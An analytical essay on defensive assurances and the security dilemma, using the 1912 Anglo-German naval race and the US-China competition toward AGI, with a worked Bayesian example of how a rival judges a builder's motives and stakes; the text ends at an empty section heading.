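# Defensive assurances in an arms buildup when the two sides see different stakes

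## The security dilemma and the problem of reading a buildup

States that build up their arms usually say they are protecting themselves, and their rivals have to decide whether to believe them. A defensive assurance is a statement or act meant to convince a rival that the builder will not use a capability to attack or dominate it. Since the early Cold War, scholars of international relations have debated when such assurances can work. Much of that debate starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to be safer make another side less safe, so both may arm although neither wants to attack. The same problem now comes up with artificial intelligence, where companies and governments say they have to build powerful systems because it would be dangerous to let somebody else do it first.

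The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows how hard it can be to read a buildup. In February 1912 Winston Churchill, newly in charge of the Royal Navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, said in a speech in Glasgow that British naval power was "essentially defensive" (the Churchill Archives Centre has published extracts). He argued that Britain and its empire would perish without supremacy at sea, whereas Germany had been a great power before it owned a single ship, so its fleet was something of a luxury. "It is existence to us; it is expansion to them," he said. He also promised that if the competition sharpened, Britain would widen its margin over other navies, so that anyone trying to catch up would fall further behind.

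A German minister could read Churchill's speech, which called the German navy a "luxury", as a sign of either fear or ambition. Britain was an island that lived on imported food, and Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, had told the King that no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But Britain also had a world empire, and the speech could be taken as telling a newcomer that it had no business at sea. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls the British position "half correct". The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel British ships could hold their colonies and trade hostage. *Naval Supremacy*, a cabled press report from that week in Papers Past, reports that even *The Times*, which liked the speech, thought "luxury" a badly chosen word because Germany had seaborne commerce to protect.

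Five years earlier, a British official had worked on the opposite problem, what the German fleet was for. In *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, Crowe (1907) reviewed Prussia's history of planned conquest and the Emperor's remarks about tridents and maritime dominion, and came away with the impression that Germany wanted a much more dominant place in the world. He then offered two explanations. Either Germany was consciously seeking hegemony, first in Europe and then in the world, which would account for its tenacity in building ships, or it had no plan, only a "vague, confused, and unpractical statesmanship" under an erratic ruler. Neither explanation involves fear, though Crowe did think that Bismarck's dread of a hostile coalition had led Germany to bully Britain in the 1880s in the hope of pushing it into an alliance.

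### What counts as a defensive assurance

Churchill's speech mixes an assurance with a threat, and it helps to distinguish the two. A state that threatens a rival says what the rival will suffer if it takes some step, while a state that promises a reward says what the rival will gain. In an alliance guarantee, the speaker commits to defend a friend against somebody else. In a defensive assurance, the speaker tells the rival what it will refrain from doing with its own power.

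When Khrushchev offered in 1962 to take Soviet missiles out of Cuba, he added an assurance to this concession. He told Kennedy that the Soviets were "of sound mind" and knew they could not launch a successful attack on the United States. According to Jervis, this was meant to show the Americans that they had no reason to strike first in self-defence.

Jervis also quotes a less successful assurance, from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. The treaty was a guarantee among friends, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson also addressed the countries outside it. He said that a nation with no plans for aggression had no cause to fear the treaty, and that any nation that felt targeted should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. These statements were close to useless as assurances because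 they implied that an innocent state would not be frightened, so any Soviet objection became evidence of Soviet guilt.

Even a well-made assurance is reliable only for a limited time. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis points out, and cannot fully bind themselves either, since they may change their minds or find new opportunities. A rival that fully believes assurances about the current government's intentions still has some reason to hedge against the next government.

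### How arming for safety frightens others

The classic statement of the security dilemma is Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz starts from groups that live alongside each other with no authority above them. Each has to worry that another will attack, subject or annihilate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn, even if no group is an aggressor. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the cycle has no natural stopping point. Herz thought the atomic standoff was the extreme case of a problem human societies had faced since the beginning of history.

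Jervis ties the security dilemma to the means states use to protect themselves. A person who is afraid of crime can move to a safer neighbourhood or put bars on the windows, and only criminals have reason to mind. States have few such measures. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast, stop any trade and cut off any colony. Between the wars, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. That may well have been true, but Japan was worried about the effects of British policy, not British intentions.

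A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reproduces in a footnote, shows how someone inside a security dilemma can reason. The writer compared railways that Britain and Russia might build towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, he wrote, it would gain a "defensive advantage". If only Russia built, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money but be no worse off than before, so he recommended building. He never considered that neither side might build, and he does not seem to have noticed that he called the same kind of railway defensive if it was British and offensive if it was Russian.

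Jervis compares the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who trap a stag together will all eat well, but any one of them can leave his post to chase a rabbit and lose the stag for the rest. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may chase the rabbit because he isn't sure of the others. A man who will starve if he eats nothing that day will probably chase it even if he trusts his companions quite a lot. Jervis thinks the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell the two apart.

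Misunderstanding makes the security dilemma worse. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will see no innocent reason for a rival to arm in response. When the rival does arm, the government concludes that the rival must be aggressive and arms further.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis had worked out where that leads in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which contrasts two accounts of how wars come about. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on American foreign policy, summarizes both. In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens a rival to make it behave better. The rival, frightened or angry, behaves worse, and the first state decides that its punishment was too mild. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In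 the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to calm its rival, but the rival concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the first state finally refuses, the rival may not take the refusal seriously and may push on into a war that neither side expected.

If Churchill had announced in Glasgow that Britain would lay down fewer battleships that year, the effect would have depended on why Germany was building. If Germany feared for its trade and colonies, a slightly less menacing British fleet would have reduced its need for new ships, and the Admiralty could have relaxed in turn as German yards slowed down. If Germany wanted to displace Britain, Berlin would have learned that its shipbuilding had made London give ground, and would have had every reason to build faster. Churchill actually promised to widen the British margin, which might have discouraged an ambitious Germany but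 would have further alarmed a frightened one.

The right policy depends on whether the rival is content with the status quo, which policymakers cannot observe directly, and governments have misjudged it badly. Jervis thinks the British were predisposed, partly by their understanding of the origins of the First World War, to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the status quo, but Jervis writes that against Hitler's Germany it "helped destroy Europe".

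Glaser (1992) argues in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that evidence that German leaders wanted to expand and deliberately provoked the First World War does not by itself refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that insecurity was not the reason they wanted to expand.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes offer some conditions for telling which model applies. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only probing to see whether anyone has noticed and will take any concession as weakness. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, or when they give it resources that would help it take more later. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors that do not recognise themselves as such, like the notes' "neurotic Wilhelmine states", which forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it. This type is close to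 Crowe's second explanation of German conduct. Because the safer response may depend on how the rival sees itself, an observer has to judge that as well as what the rival wants.

### Security seekers, greedy states and what a rival can learn

The two models assume different kinds of rival, which political scientists now call security seekers and greedy states. A security seeker arms only to protect what it has, while a greedy state would expand at a rival's expense even if it were already safe. Glaser preferred "greedy" and "not-greedy" to the older terms "expansionist" and "status quo" because a state may want to expand either out of greed or to make itself safer, and the older terms blur the two motives. A security seeker may still seize territory, or even start a war, because it thinks it must do so to be safe, and its neighbours may have to deter it. The difference between the two types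 would be clearest if each could be certain that its rival would stay disarmed. A security seeker would then be glad to stay disarmed too, like a hunter who prefers the stag, while a greedy state would see a chance to expand.

A state can also be both greedy and insecure. Glaser criticizes the two models for leaving out such states, which firmness alone may frighten and conciliation alone may tempt. He adds that facing a rival like this can call for much the same policy as not knowing which kind of rival one faces, and that greed and insecurity both come in degrees.

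Theorists use the word "type" for the trait of a rival that the observer cannot see. In the simplest version there are two types, security seeker and greedy state, and each state knows its own type but not the other's. The observer's prior belief is what it thinks before anything new happens, for example that the rival is probably but not certainly a security seeker. Updating is changing that belief in light of what the rival does. How far the belief should move depends on how much more likely one type was than the other to act that way. If both types would have built the same ships, seeing the ships should not change the observer's belief.

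Crowe found a flaw in the theory that Germany had a master plan to overthrow Britain. A government patiently preparing to do so would have taken great care to stay friendly until its fleet was ready, but the German government had spent two decades picking quarrels.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, uses the same logic against Jervis, who had observed that states often cannot read motives from military forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. Governments may do this, but the reasoning is faulty because ambiguous evidence is no reason to become more suspicious. Assuming the worst can also lead a state into needlessly provocative policies. Drawing on a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, Glaser argues that spirals can still occur between careful reasoners if the rival merely thinks the builder might already feel safe. Arms bought out of fear could then look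 like a sign of greed, since a state that felt safe would have no other reason to buy them.

Prior beliefs also matter a great deal in the laboratory. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with experimental subjects and found that signals of peaceful intent moved behaviour in the predicted direction, but subjects cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts. Whether reassurance was feasible depended heavily on the initial level of trust. Governments may behave differently from experimental subjects, but the finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reassure a rival that is already suspicious.

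### The AI competition

In AI, the builders are mostly private companies. The most capable models, known as frontier systems, come from American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and from Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The more advanced AI expected to follow is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the common definition, AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), most contributors add that such a system would act with some autonomy. "Powerful AI" generally means systems at or above this level. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but CNAS judges that it does not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and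 may never do so.

Rivals care so much because of the claim that the first owner of such a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep that position. Specialists dispute this, but a government in Beijing or Washington may act on the possibility anyway. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state's fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm it in a single blow could prompt a preventive attack, one made now to stop the rival from becoming more dangerous later, even if that ability is a technical fantasy. A state that is building AGI and wants to avoid being attacked can harden and hide its facilities, or threaten to retaliate. It can also try to reassure its rival, for instance by being open about what it is doing, but the rival must then decide whether to believe it.

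## What a stake is, and how two sides can differ about it

Whether a rival believes a defensive assurance depends partly on how much the rival thinks there is to win or lose. When a government says it has to arm because defeat would be catastrophic, it is making a claim about stakes. Its rival will compare that claim with its own estimate, and the two can differ for several reasons.

### The four parts of a stake

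A competitor believes that winning would bring some gain, G, and that losing would bring some loss, L, both measured from where things stand today. It also has some idea of the probability, p, that the capability will actually deliver these outcomes, and of how soon. A simple way to put the parts together is:

stakes = p × (G + L) × d

Here d is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller the further in the future the result is. The probability p concerns the technology, so a side may be confident of finishing first and still doubt that it will gain much by doing so.

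Suppose governments A and B agree that winning would be worth 100 units and losing would be worth -100, a gap of 200. A thinks the capability has an even chance of working, while B thinks the chance is one in twenty. Leaving delay aside, the stakes are 100 for A and 10 for B. Losing would be equally bad for both, but A has reason to spend ten times as much to prevent it. If B also thinks the result is so distant that it should count for half, its stake drops to 5.

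Rivals can also disagree about what winning would bring. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists four capabilities that enthusiasts have claimed for AGI: offensive power that nobody can defend against, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that could manipulate a rival's political system. A government that expects only the growth will set G much lower than a government that expects all four.

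The loss from coming second can vary too. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private lab. A government that thought this way would see only a modest loss in coming second, even if it expected AGI to be very powerful.

On timing, Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same 2025 volume, forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought it would take more than a few years after that to spread through major economies and militaries. The formula treats timing as a simple discount, but a result that arrives next year also leaves a rival less time to catch up or prepare its defences, so the loss may be bigger.

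### Real, believed, professed and attributed stakes

"The stakes" can mean four things, and people often don't say which they mean. The real stakes are what would follow from winning or losing, which nobody knows during the competition. The perceived stakes are what a side believes they are. Its professed stakes are what it says they are in public, which may be higher than it believes if it wants money from a legislature, or lower if it wants rivals to leave it alone. The attributed stakes are what the rival thinks that side believes.

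Two rivals have asymmetric perceived stakes when they believe different amounts are at stake, even if neither notices the difference. In the example above, B might assume that A also sees modest stakes of 10. B would then see A's effort as far out of proportion to the stakes, whatever A's actual reasons were.

### Resolve and capability

Deterrence theorists have a similar-sounding idea, the balance of interests, meaning which side cares more about a disputed object. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, compares an intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. He compares such a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more. Fearon thinks Kim Jong Un plausibly cares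 more about keeping power in North Korea than China, the United States or South Korea cares about removing him.

In that example, Washington and Pyongyang could expect the same consequences if the regime fell, and Kim would still care more because it is his regime. Asymmetric perceived stakes can instead come from a disagreement about how the world works, such as whether a technology will do what its promoters claim. If the governments shared everything they knew, their disagreement about the technology should narrow, but Kim would be as attached to his position as before. The two kinds of difference overlap when rivals differ over how much they would lose, since an island that imports its food really does have more to lose at sea.

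Unequal capability is separate from unequal stakes, since a country can have a much larger arsenal than its rival and a much smaller stake in the quarrel. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but Fearon points out that this has given it no noticeable ability to make Kim stop his weapons programme. In 1912, Britain claimed to have both the larger fleet and the larger stake.

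### The Anglo-German naval race

In Glasgow, Churchill called the German fleet a luxury, meaning that Germany had much less to lose at sea than Britain did. According to extracts from the Churchill Archives Centre, he added that the British navy could not threaten a single village on the Continent, however large it grew. The Spectator (1912) reported that he called it quite untrue that the two countries ran equal risks at sea.

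German officials put their own loss much higher. In the memorandum that accompanied the Navy Law of 1900, they called the security of Germany's economic development and world trade "a life question". They warned that even one year of unsuccessful naval war would wipe out Germany's sea trade and bring disaster at home. They wanted a battle fleet so strong that even the greatest naval power would endanger its own position in the world by fighting it.

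An internal draft from February 1900, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"*, explains more fully how the fleet was meant to secure Germany against an English attack. The drafter, in the budget department of the Imperial Naval Office, accepted that Germany could never do serious damage to British trade, because Britain had too many ships and bases overseas. But Britain had no army that could protect it if its home fleet lost a battle. The drafter therefore expected that Britain would not dare to attack if Germany's fleet could take on the home fleet. The planned expansion would raise the German battle fleet from one-third to two-thirds of British strength. The drafter thought Britain could not simply offset this by building more ships, since it had many old ships to replace and trouble finding sailors.

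The internal draft and the public memorandum give much the same reasons, which is weak evidence that the naval office believed them. The evidence is weak because a budget department also has to make a case for money. Bönker (2015) writes in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, also saw the fleet as a way to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal global empire. So Churchill's word "expansion" was partly accurate. But the German plan for safety also worked by threatening the one thing that Churchill said Britain could not survive losing.

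Churchill spoke while the war secretary, Richard Haldane, was in Berlin seeking a naval agreement. "Luxury" sounded worse in German, and *Luxusflotte*, or luxury fleet, became an angry catchphrase. Much of the Liberal press in Britain also disliked the speech, and Churchill's colleagues reproached him for it. Haldane then came home and told the Cabinet that the speech had helped him. He had been using nearly the same arguments with the German Chancellor, and had read passages from the speech to the Emperor and Tirpitz.

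In March, Churchill gave the House of Commons the figures behind his threat to widen the margin (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13*, 1912). Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts, the big-gun ships that now dominated naval planning, than Germany as long as Germany kept to its existing naval law. For every ship Germany added beyond that law, Britain would add two. The table shows the new ships this required over six years.

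| German programme | German ships | British ships | British margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Two extra ships | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| Three extra ships | 15 | 27 | 12 |

Churchill also proposed a shipbuilding "holiday" for both countries. If Germany built none of the three ships he expected from it in 1913, Britain would cancel five of its own. He told the House that Germany's position relative to Britain would not improve if it built more ships or worsen if it built fewer.

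German newspapers were divided over the speech. *Naval Policy* (1912), in the Christchurch *Star*, reported that the *Kölnische Zeitung* said officials did not regard it as a challenge, while the *Vossische Zeitung* complained that the English forgot Germany had other considerations besides Britain. German officials may have ordered some of the outrage. A catalogue entry at the Churchill Archives Centre (1912) describes a letter in which the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that a German naval writer had called the March speech fair, and that the Imperial Naval Office had then ordered him to call it an outrage. This is second-hand and comes from a British official, but if it is true, anyone in London who used that writer's articles to judge German opinion would have been misled.

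The talks failed. Britain offered to declare that it would make no unprovoked attack on Germany, but Berlin wanted a promise of neutrality if somebody forced a war on Germany. London thought such a promise might stop it from helping France. In June 1912 the Reichstag passed the enlarged programme, which would keep nearly four-fifths of the fleet ready for war all year round. Britain kept its lead and, according to Bönker, entered the war in 1914 with forty-five dreadnoughts in service or under construction, against twenty-six for Germany. This ratio, a little over seventeen to ten, was close to the one Churchill had announced for new ships.

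Bönker thinks the negotiations never had a chance, because neither country would sign an agreement that left it worse off, and he dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. The International Churchill Society (2015) describes the naval holiday, which Churchill proposed publicly three times before the war, as a sincere attempt to stop the race. Both could be partly right, since Churchill may have wanted a pause that would also have preserved Britain's lead at a lower cost.

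Britain and Germany broadly agreed about what battleships could do. They disagreed mostly about how much each side had to lose, and Churchill attributed a much smaller stake to Germany than German officials claimed. Germany's estimate of its own stake also changed as the race went on. Bönker writes that losing the shipbuilding race added to a panic among German elites about losing their place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for Germany's brinkmanship in July 1914. He doesn't think the naval race itself caused the decision to go to war. Historians still dispute how much the race mattered even to Britain. Many who study the Royal Navy now play it down, and British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906.

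### The low estimate for AI: Fearon's argument

With AI, specialists disagree much more about whether the capability will live up to expectations. Washington and Beijing also describe the stakes differently. Fearon makes the best-developed case for a low estimate of the stakes, starting from nuclear weapons.

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. There is no reliable defence against them, and an attacker can't reliably destroy them first if their owner has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. This is why a country as poor as North Korea is fairly safe from invasion. For AGI to let its owner conquer or dictate to a nuclear rival, it has to remove this threat of retaliation, either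 by destroying the rival's weapons in one blow or by providing a nearly perfect defence against them.

Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike dependable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could make this harder with decoys, or hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country. A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system, but probably only for a while, and the rival could protect its most important systems by disconnecting them from outside networks. Even a very intelligent machine also can't predict random choices, such as a general's private coin toss to choose his route of attack.

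Fearon sees a perfect defence as even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and if missile defences became excellent, a nuclear state could try to smuggle its bombs in. He points out that smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.

Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not suddenly make a state much better able to take territory from a nuclear power. Faster economic growth would not change this, since the United States is already vastly richer than nuclear-armed North Korea. He still expects AGI to matter a great deal. He worries that it could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and that even small improvements in first-strike technology might start a dangerous arms race between states.

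This is a good argument about conquest, but a country with no nuclear weapons of its own can take much less comfort from it. Fearon also says he has no answer if AGI could brainwash the people who run a country's nuclear forces, though he thinks that idea fanciful. Anyone who takes seriously the fourth item on Mueller's list, the manipulation of political systems, will put the probability higher than Fearon does.

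### The high estimate: decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he had "complete world domination" in mind. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces how the idea entered arguments for an American race to powerful AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, which is debatable, since the United States has robust military superiority over North Korea and still can't dictate to it.

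Many advocates of racing base their argument on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build their own successors. Developers could run many copies of such a system, each working much faster than a person, and each generation would help build a better one. A small lead could then become a very large one before anyone else caught up. Whoever had that lead could apply it to weapons, cyberattacks and scientific research at once.

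Mateusz separates claims that advocates of racing usually combine. AI might in principle be able to give a superpower a decisive advantage, yet the United States might be unable to gain that advantage soon enough to justify the investment. Two further questions are whether American dominance would be good and whether racing would still be the best policy once China had reacted to it. A reader who accepts that AI could give a superpower such an advantage may still reject the other claims.

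Mateusz especially doubts the practical claim. The United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the political results it wanted. Mateusz also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker than the wars because no government has had much reason to force contact, and Mateusz admits that other factors are involved.

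The writer Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, raises a different objection. He says Chinese labs are behind the American ones, but not by years, so they could probably build a superintelligence soon after the Americans did. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen replies that getting the bomb first mattered very much during the Second World War, though it is less clear that coming second mattered as much in the Cold War. He thinks how much the United States and China are in a race depends partly on whether they are already in an existential struggle. Two people with identical technical forecasts could therefore still disagree about the stakes.

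The length of the lead matters for Fearon's argument too. Some of his countermeasures, such as new submarines and better-hidden weapons, would take time to build, and someone who expects AI to leap ahead within months may think they would come too late. Fearon replies that the attacker also has to wait, because it needs factories and trained forces to turn a new design into a working weapon. I think this reply is stronger for missiles than for cyberattacks, which need much less hardware. Fearon says he doesn't know whether one side could quietly gain the ability to disable a rival's military networks, an ability that could greatly help a conventional attack in the short run.

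### When leaders are wrong about the stakes

Governments have to act on the stakes they perceive, and Mueller thinks these perceptions matter more for stability than the truth about AGI. He argues that AI would cause a war only if the race made some leader more interested in using force and that leader then decided force was worth the risk. Both steps depend partly on what the leader believes. Mueller cites Japan, which launched a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941, and thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders could feel a similar desperation if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

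Neither Mueller nor Fearon thinks AI would easily lead to war. Mueller notes that leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly and that the harm from a war between great powers is obvious, though a small or secret attack on a rival's AI programme would be harder to deter. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike because of a new faith in AI. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do if its rival is insecure about it. He adds that the American government has relatively little influence over such claims, since companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

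## How a rival infers motives when it sees smaller stakes

A rival that sees small stakes in a capability has to explain why another state is spending heavily on it. The builder may be ambitious, or it may expect far more from the capability and fear coming second. A small calculation shows how much depends on which explanation the rival finds more likely.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative assumptions. Before the buildup, the rival thinks the builder is a security seeker with probability 0.6 and greedy with probability 0.4. A greedy state builds with probability 0.9. A security seeker builds with probability 0.8 if it thinks the stakes are high, because coming second would then be dangerous, and with probability 0.2 if it thinks they are low. Let q be the probability the rival assigns, before the buildup, to the builder sincerely seeing high stakes.

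Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to follow with a crowd. Imagine 1,000 states that all look just like this one to the rival. About 400 are greedy, and 360 of those build. If the rival is certain that the builder sees low stakes (q = 0), it expects only 120 of the 600 security seekers to build. So 120 of the 480 builders are security seekers, and the rival's belief that it faces one falls from 0.6 to 0.25. If it is certain that the builder sees high stakes (q = 1), it expects 480 security seekers to build, and the belief is 480 out of 840, or 0.57. At q = 0.5 it is 300 out of 660, or 0.45. As a formula:

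belief = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.36), where b = 0.2 + 0.6q

Here b is the probability that a security seeker builds. The rival's estimate of the builder's motives can more than double as q changes, even though q describes only the builder's view of the technology.

But even a rival that fully believes in the builder's fear ends up slightly below its initial 0.6 belief that the builder is a security seeker. Frightened security seekers and greedy states both usually build, so the rival learns almost nothing from the buildup about which one it is facing. Even if security seekers always built, the belief would rise only to 0.625, so the builder can at best stop its buildup from counting against it.

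The buildup should also raise the rival's estimate of the chance, q, that the builder sees high stakes, since a security seeker that saw low stakes would probably not have built. A rival that starts at q = 0.5 should move to 0.64. A rival that starts at q = 0 will stay there however large the buildup, and will attribute every new factory or warship to greed or to an odd decision by a security seeker that sees low stakes.

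The rival's starting trust matters at least as much. If it had begun 0.9 sure that the builder was a security seeker, it would still be 0.67 sure at q = 0, where nobody believes the builder's fears. If it had begun 0.3 sure, it would be only 0.28 sure at q = 1, where everybody believes them.

### When the rival would attack

The rival also has to decide whether to attack. Suppose it would lose c by launching a preventive attack, counting the war that follows, and V_B if the builder got the capability and exploited it. If the rival waits, its expected loss is V_B multiplied by the chance of exploitation. If it attacks, it loses c for certain. It therefore refrains if the chance of exploitation is at most c/V_B. This rule is adapted from a formal model in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), in which the danger is that a restrained state later turns aggressive. In the example,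 types are instead fixed and only greedy states exploit the capability, so the chance of exploitation is the chance that the builder is greedy.

V_B is a perceived loss, so it depends on the rival's doubts about the technology. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt about an American decisive strategic advantage: that it is possible at all, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. The third doubt lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of exploitation, while the first two lower V_B. If exploitation by a builder that had fully succeeded would be 12.5 times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, a rival that gives the builder a one-in-ten chance of succeeding has a V_B of 1.25c and will tolerate up to a 0.80 chance that the builder is greedy. If the rival raises the chance of success to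 eight in ten, V_B rises to 10c and it will tolerate only a 0.10 chance.

| What the rival thinks the builder sees | Rival's V_B | Chance the builder is greedy | Chance the rival will tolerate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes (q = 0) | 1.25c | 0.75 | 0.80 | Refrains, narrowly |
| High stakes (q = 1) | 1.25c | 0.43 | 0.80 | Refrains easily |
| Low stakes (q = 0) | 10c | 0.75 | 0.10 | Attacks |
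| High stakes (q = 1) | 10c | 0.43 | 0.10 | Attacks |

A rival is calmest when it thinks the builder is sincere but mistaken, frightened by a technology that will probably disappoint. The rival may find the spending foolish, but it has an innocent explanation for the buildup and does not expect to lose much if that explanation is wrong.

Suppose the rival at first thinks that the stakes are low and that the builder knows it. The builder then persuades it that the capability will be decisive. The rival's estimate of the chance that the builder is greedy falls from 0.75 to 0.43. But the rival now also sees how much it could lose, so the highest chance of greed it will tolerate falls from 0.80 to 0.10. It would have left the builder alone before, but now it attacks.

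In this last case the rival attacks a state that it thinks is probably a security seeker. It does so because it sees a 0.43 chance of a very large loss, though an outsider might mistake this for paranoia.

Believing that the builder is sincere changes the rival's decision only in a fairly narrow range of V_B. The rival attacks once V_B passes about 1.33c at q = 0, or about 2.33c at q = 1. Above 2.33c, that belief alone does not prevent an attack. A rival with a V_B of 10c would hold back at q = 1 only if it had been at least 91% sure, before the buildup, that the builder was a security seeker.

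The cost of attacking matters just as much as the loss, and it varies with the type of attack. A war against a nuclear power might be nearly as bad for the rival as being dominated by one, which would keep c/V_B close to 1. Untraceable sabotage would do the rival far less harm, so it might try sabotage at much lower levels of suspicion. The rule also assumes that the attack works. If it had only an even chance of stopping the builder, the rival's tolerance would double, from 0.10 to 0.20 in the bottom two rows, which is still well below 0.43. The rival in the last row would refrain only if the attack had less than about a one-in-four chance of success.

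Governments have sometimes fought at odds like these. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, uses Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to show that a state can start a war it may well lose without misperceiving anything. The Japanese army thought it had an even chance of winning and the navy expected to lose half its forces, but Japan's military position was getting worse, and victory would have given it more influence over its neighbours. A state that feared AI would soon enable a rival to disarm it, the case Karl Mueller warns about in Kreps and colleagues, would have a very large V_B.

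### Where the example could go wrong

The example assumes that a greedy state builds just as readily when it sees low stakes. That may be wrong, since a state that wants to dominate others has little use for a tool that it expects to fail. If a greedy state that saw low stakes built with probability 0.45 instead of 0.9, the rival's belief that it faces a security seeker would be 0.40 at q = 0. This is still below the 0.57 at q = 1, so being thought sincere would still help the builder. The advantage disappears when the greedy state's low-stakes rate falls to 0.225, and it reverses below that. At a rate of 0.1, a rival that thought the builder saw low stakes would put the probability that the builder was a security seeker at 0.75.

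The turning point is 0.225 because it is a quarter of 0.9, just as 0.2 is a quarter of 0.8. The rival's inference depends on which type loses interest faster when the stakes look low. An ambitious state in 1912 might not have lost interest quickly, because it could have used a few more battleships to press for colonies even with no hope of ruling the seas. But when a capability is worth having only if it wins everything, a greedy state that doubted it would work might drop it, while a nervous security seeker might keep a small programme as insurance.

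AI has many ordinary uses, so both types would probably build a lot of it even if neither expected a decisive advantage. If a security seeker that saw low stakes built with probability 0.6 because the products make money, the rival's belief that the builder is a security seeker would be 0.50 at q = 0 instead of 0.25. An AI buildup might therefore be weaker evidence of motives than a naval one, and it would matter less whether the rival believed the builder's fears.

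The assumption that only greedy states exploit a lead is more worrying. A frightened security seeker may also attack, thinking it has to use its lead before somebody else catches up, and the more it believes in the stakes, the stronger its reason to do so. If such a state would exploit its lead more than about 56 per cent of the time, a rival that saw low stakes would face a greater danger from a sincere builder than from one it thought was exaggerating. Past 65 per cent, the rival in the calmest row of the table would attack too. A builder that wants its fear to excuse its buildup would benefit from also showing that fear wouldn't drive it to attack.

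The example also treats q as separate from greed, and people may not keep the two apart. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis describes how logically unconnected beliefs tend to support the same policy. In the winter of 1939, Finns who thought granting the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also thought the Soviets would back down if refused, while Finns who thought the base would do little harm expected the Soviets to fight for it. The Finns who wanted to make concessions were probably right on both points, but Jervis thinks people should be suspicious when everything they believe supports the same conclusion. An official who already dislikes the builder may decide all at once that it is greedy, that it is lying about the stakes and that its technology is dangerous. This official would find it less comfortable to think the builder honest but wrong, and governments may reach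 this sincere-but-mistaken reading less often than they should according to the arithmetic.

### Motives and situations

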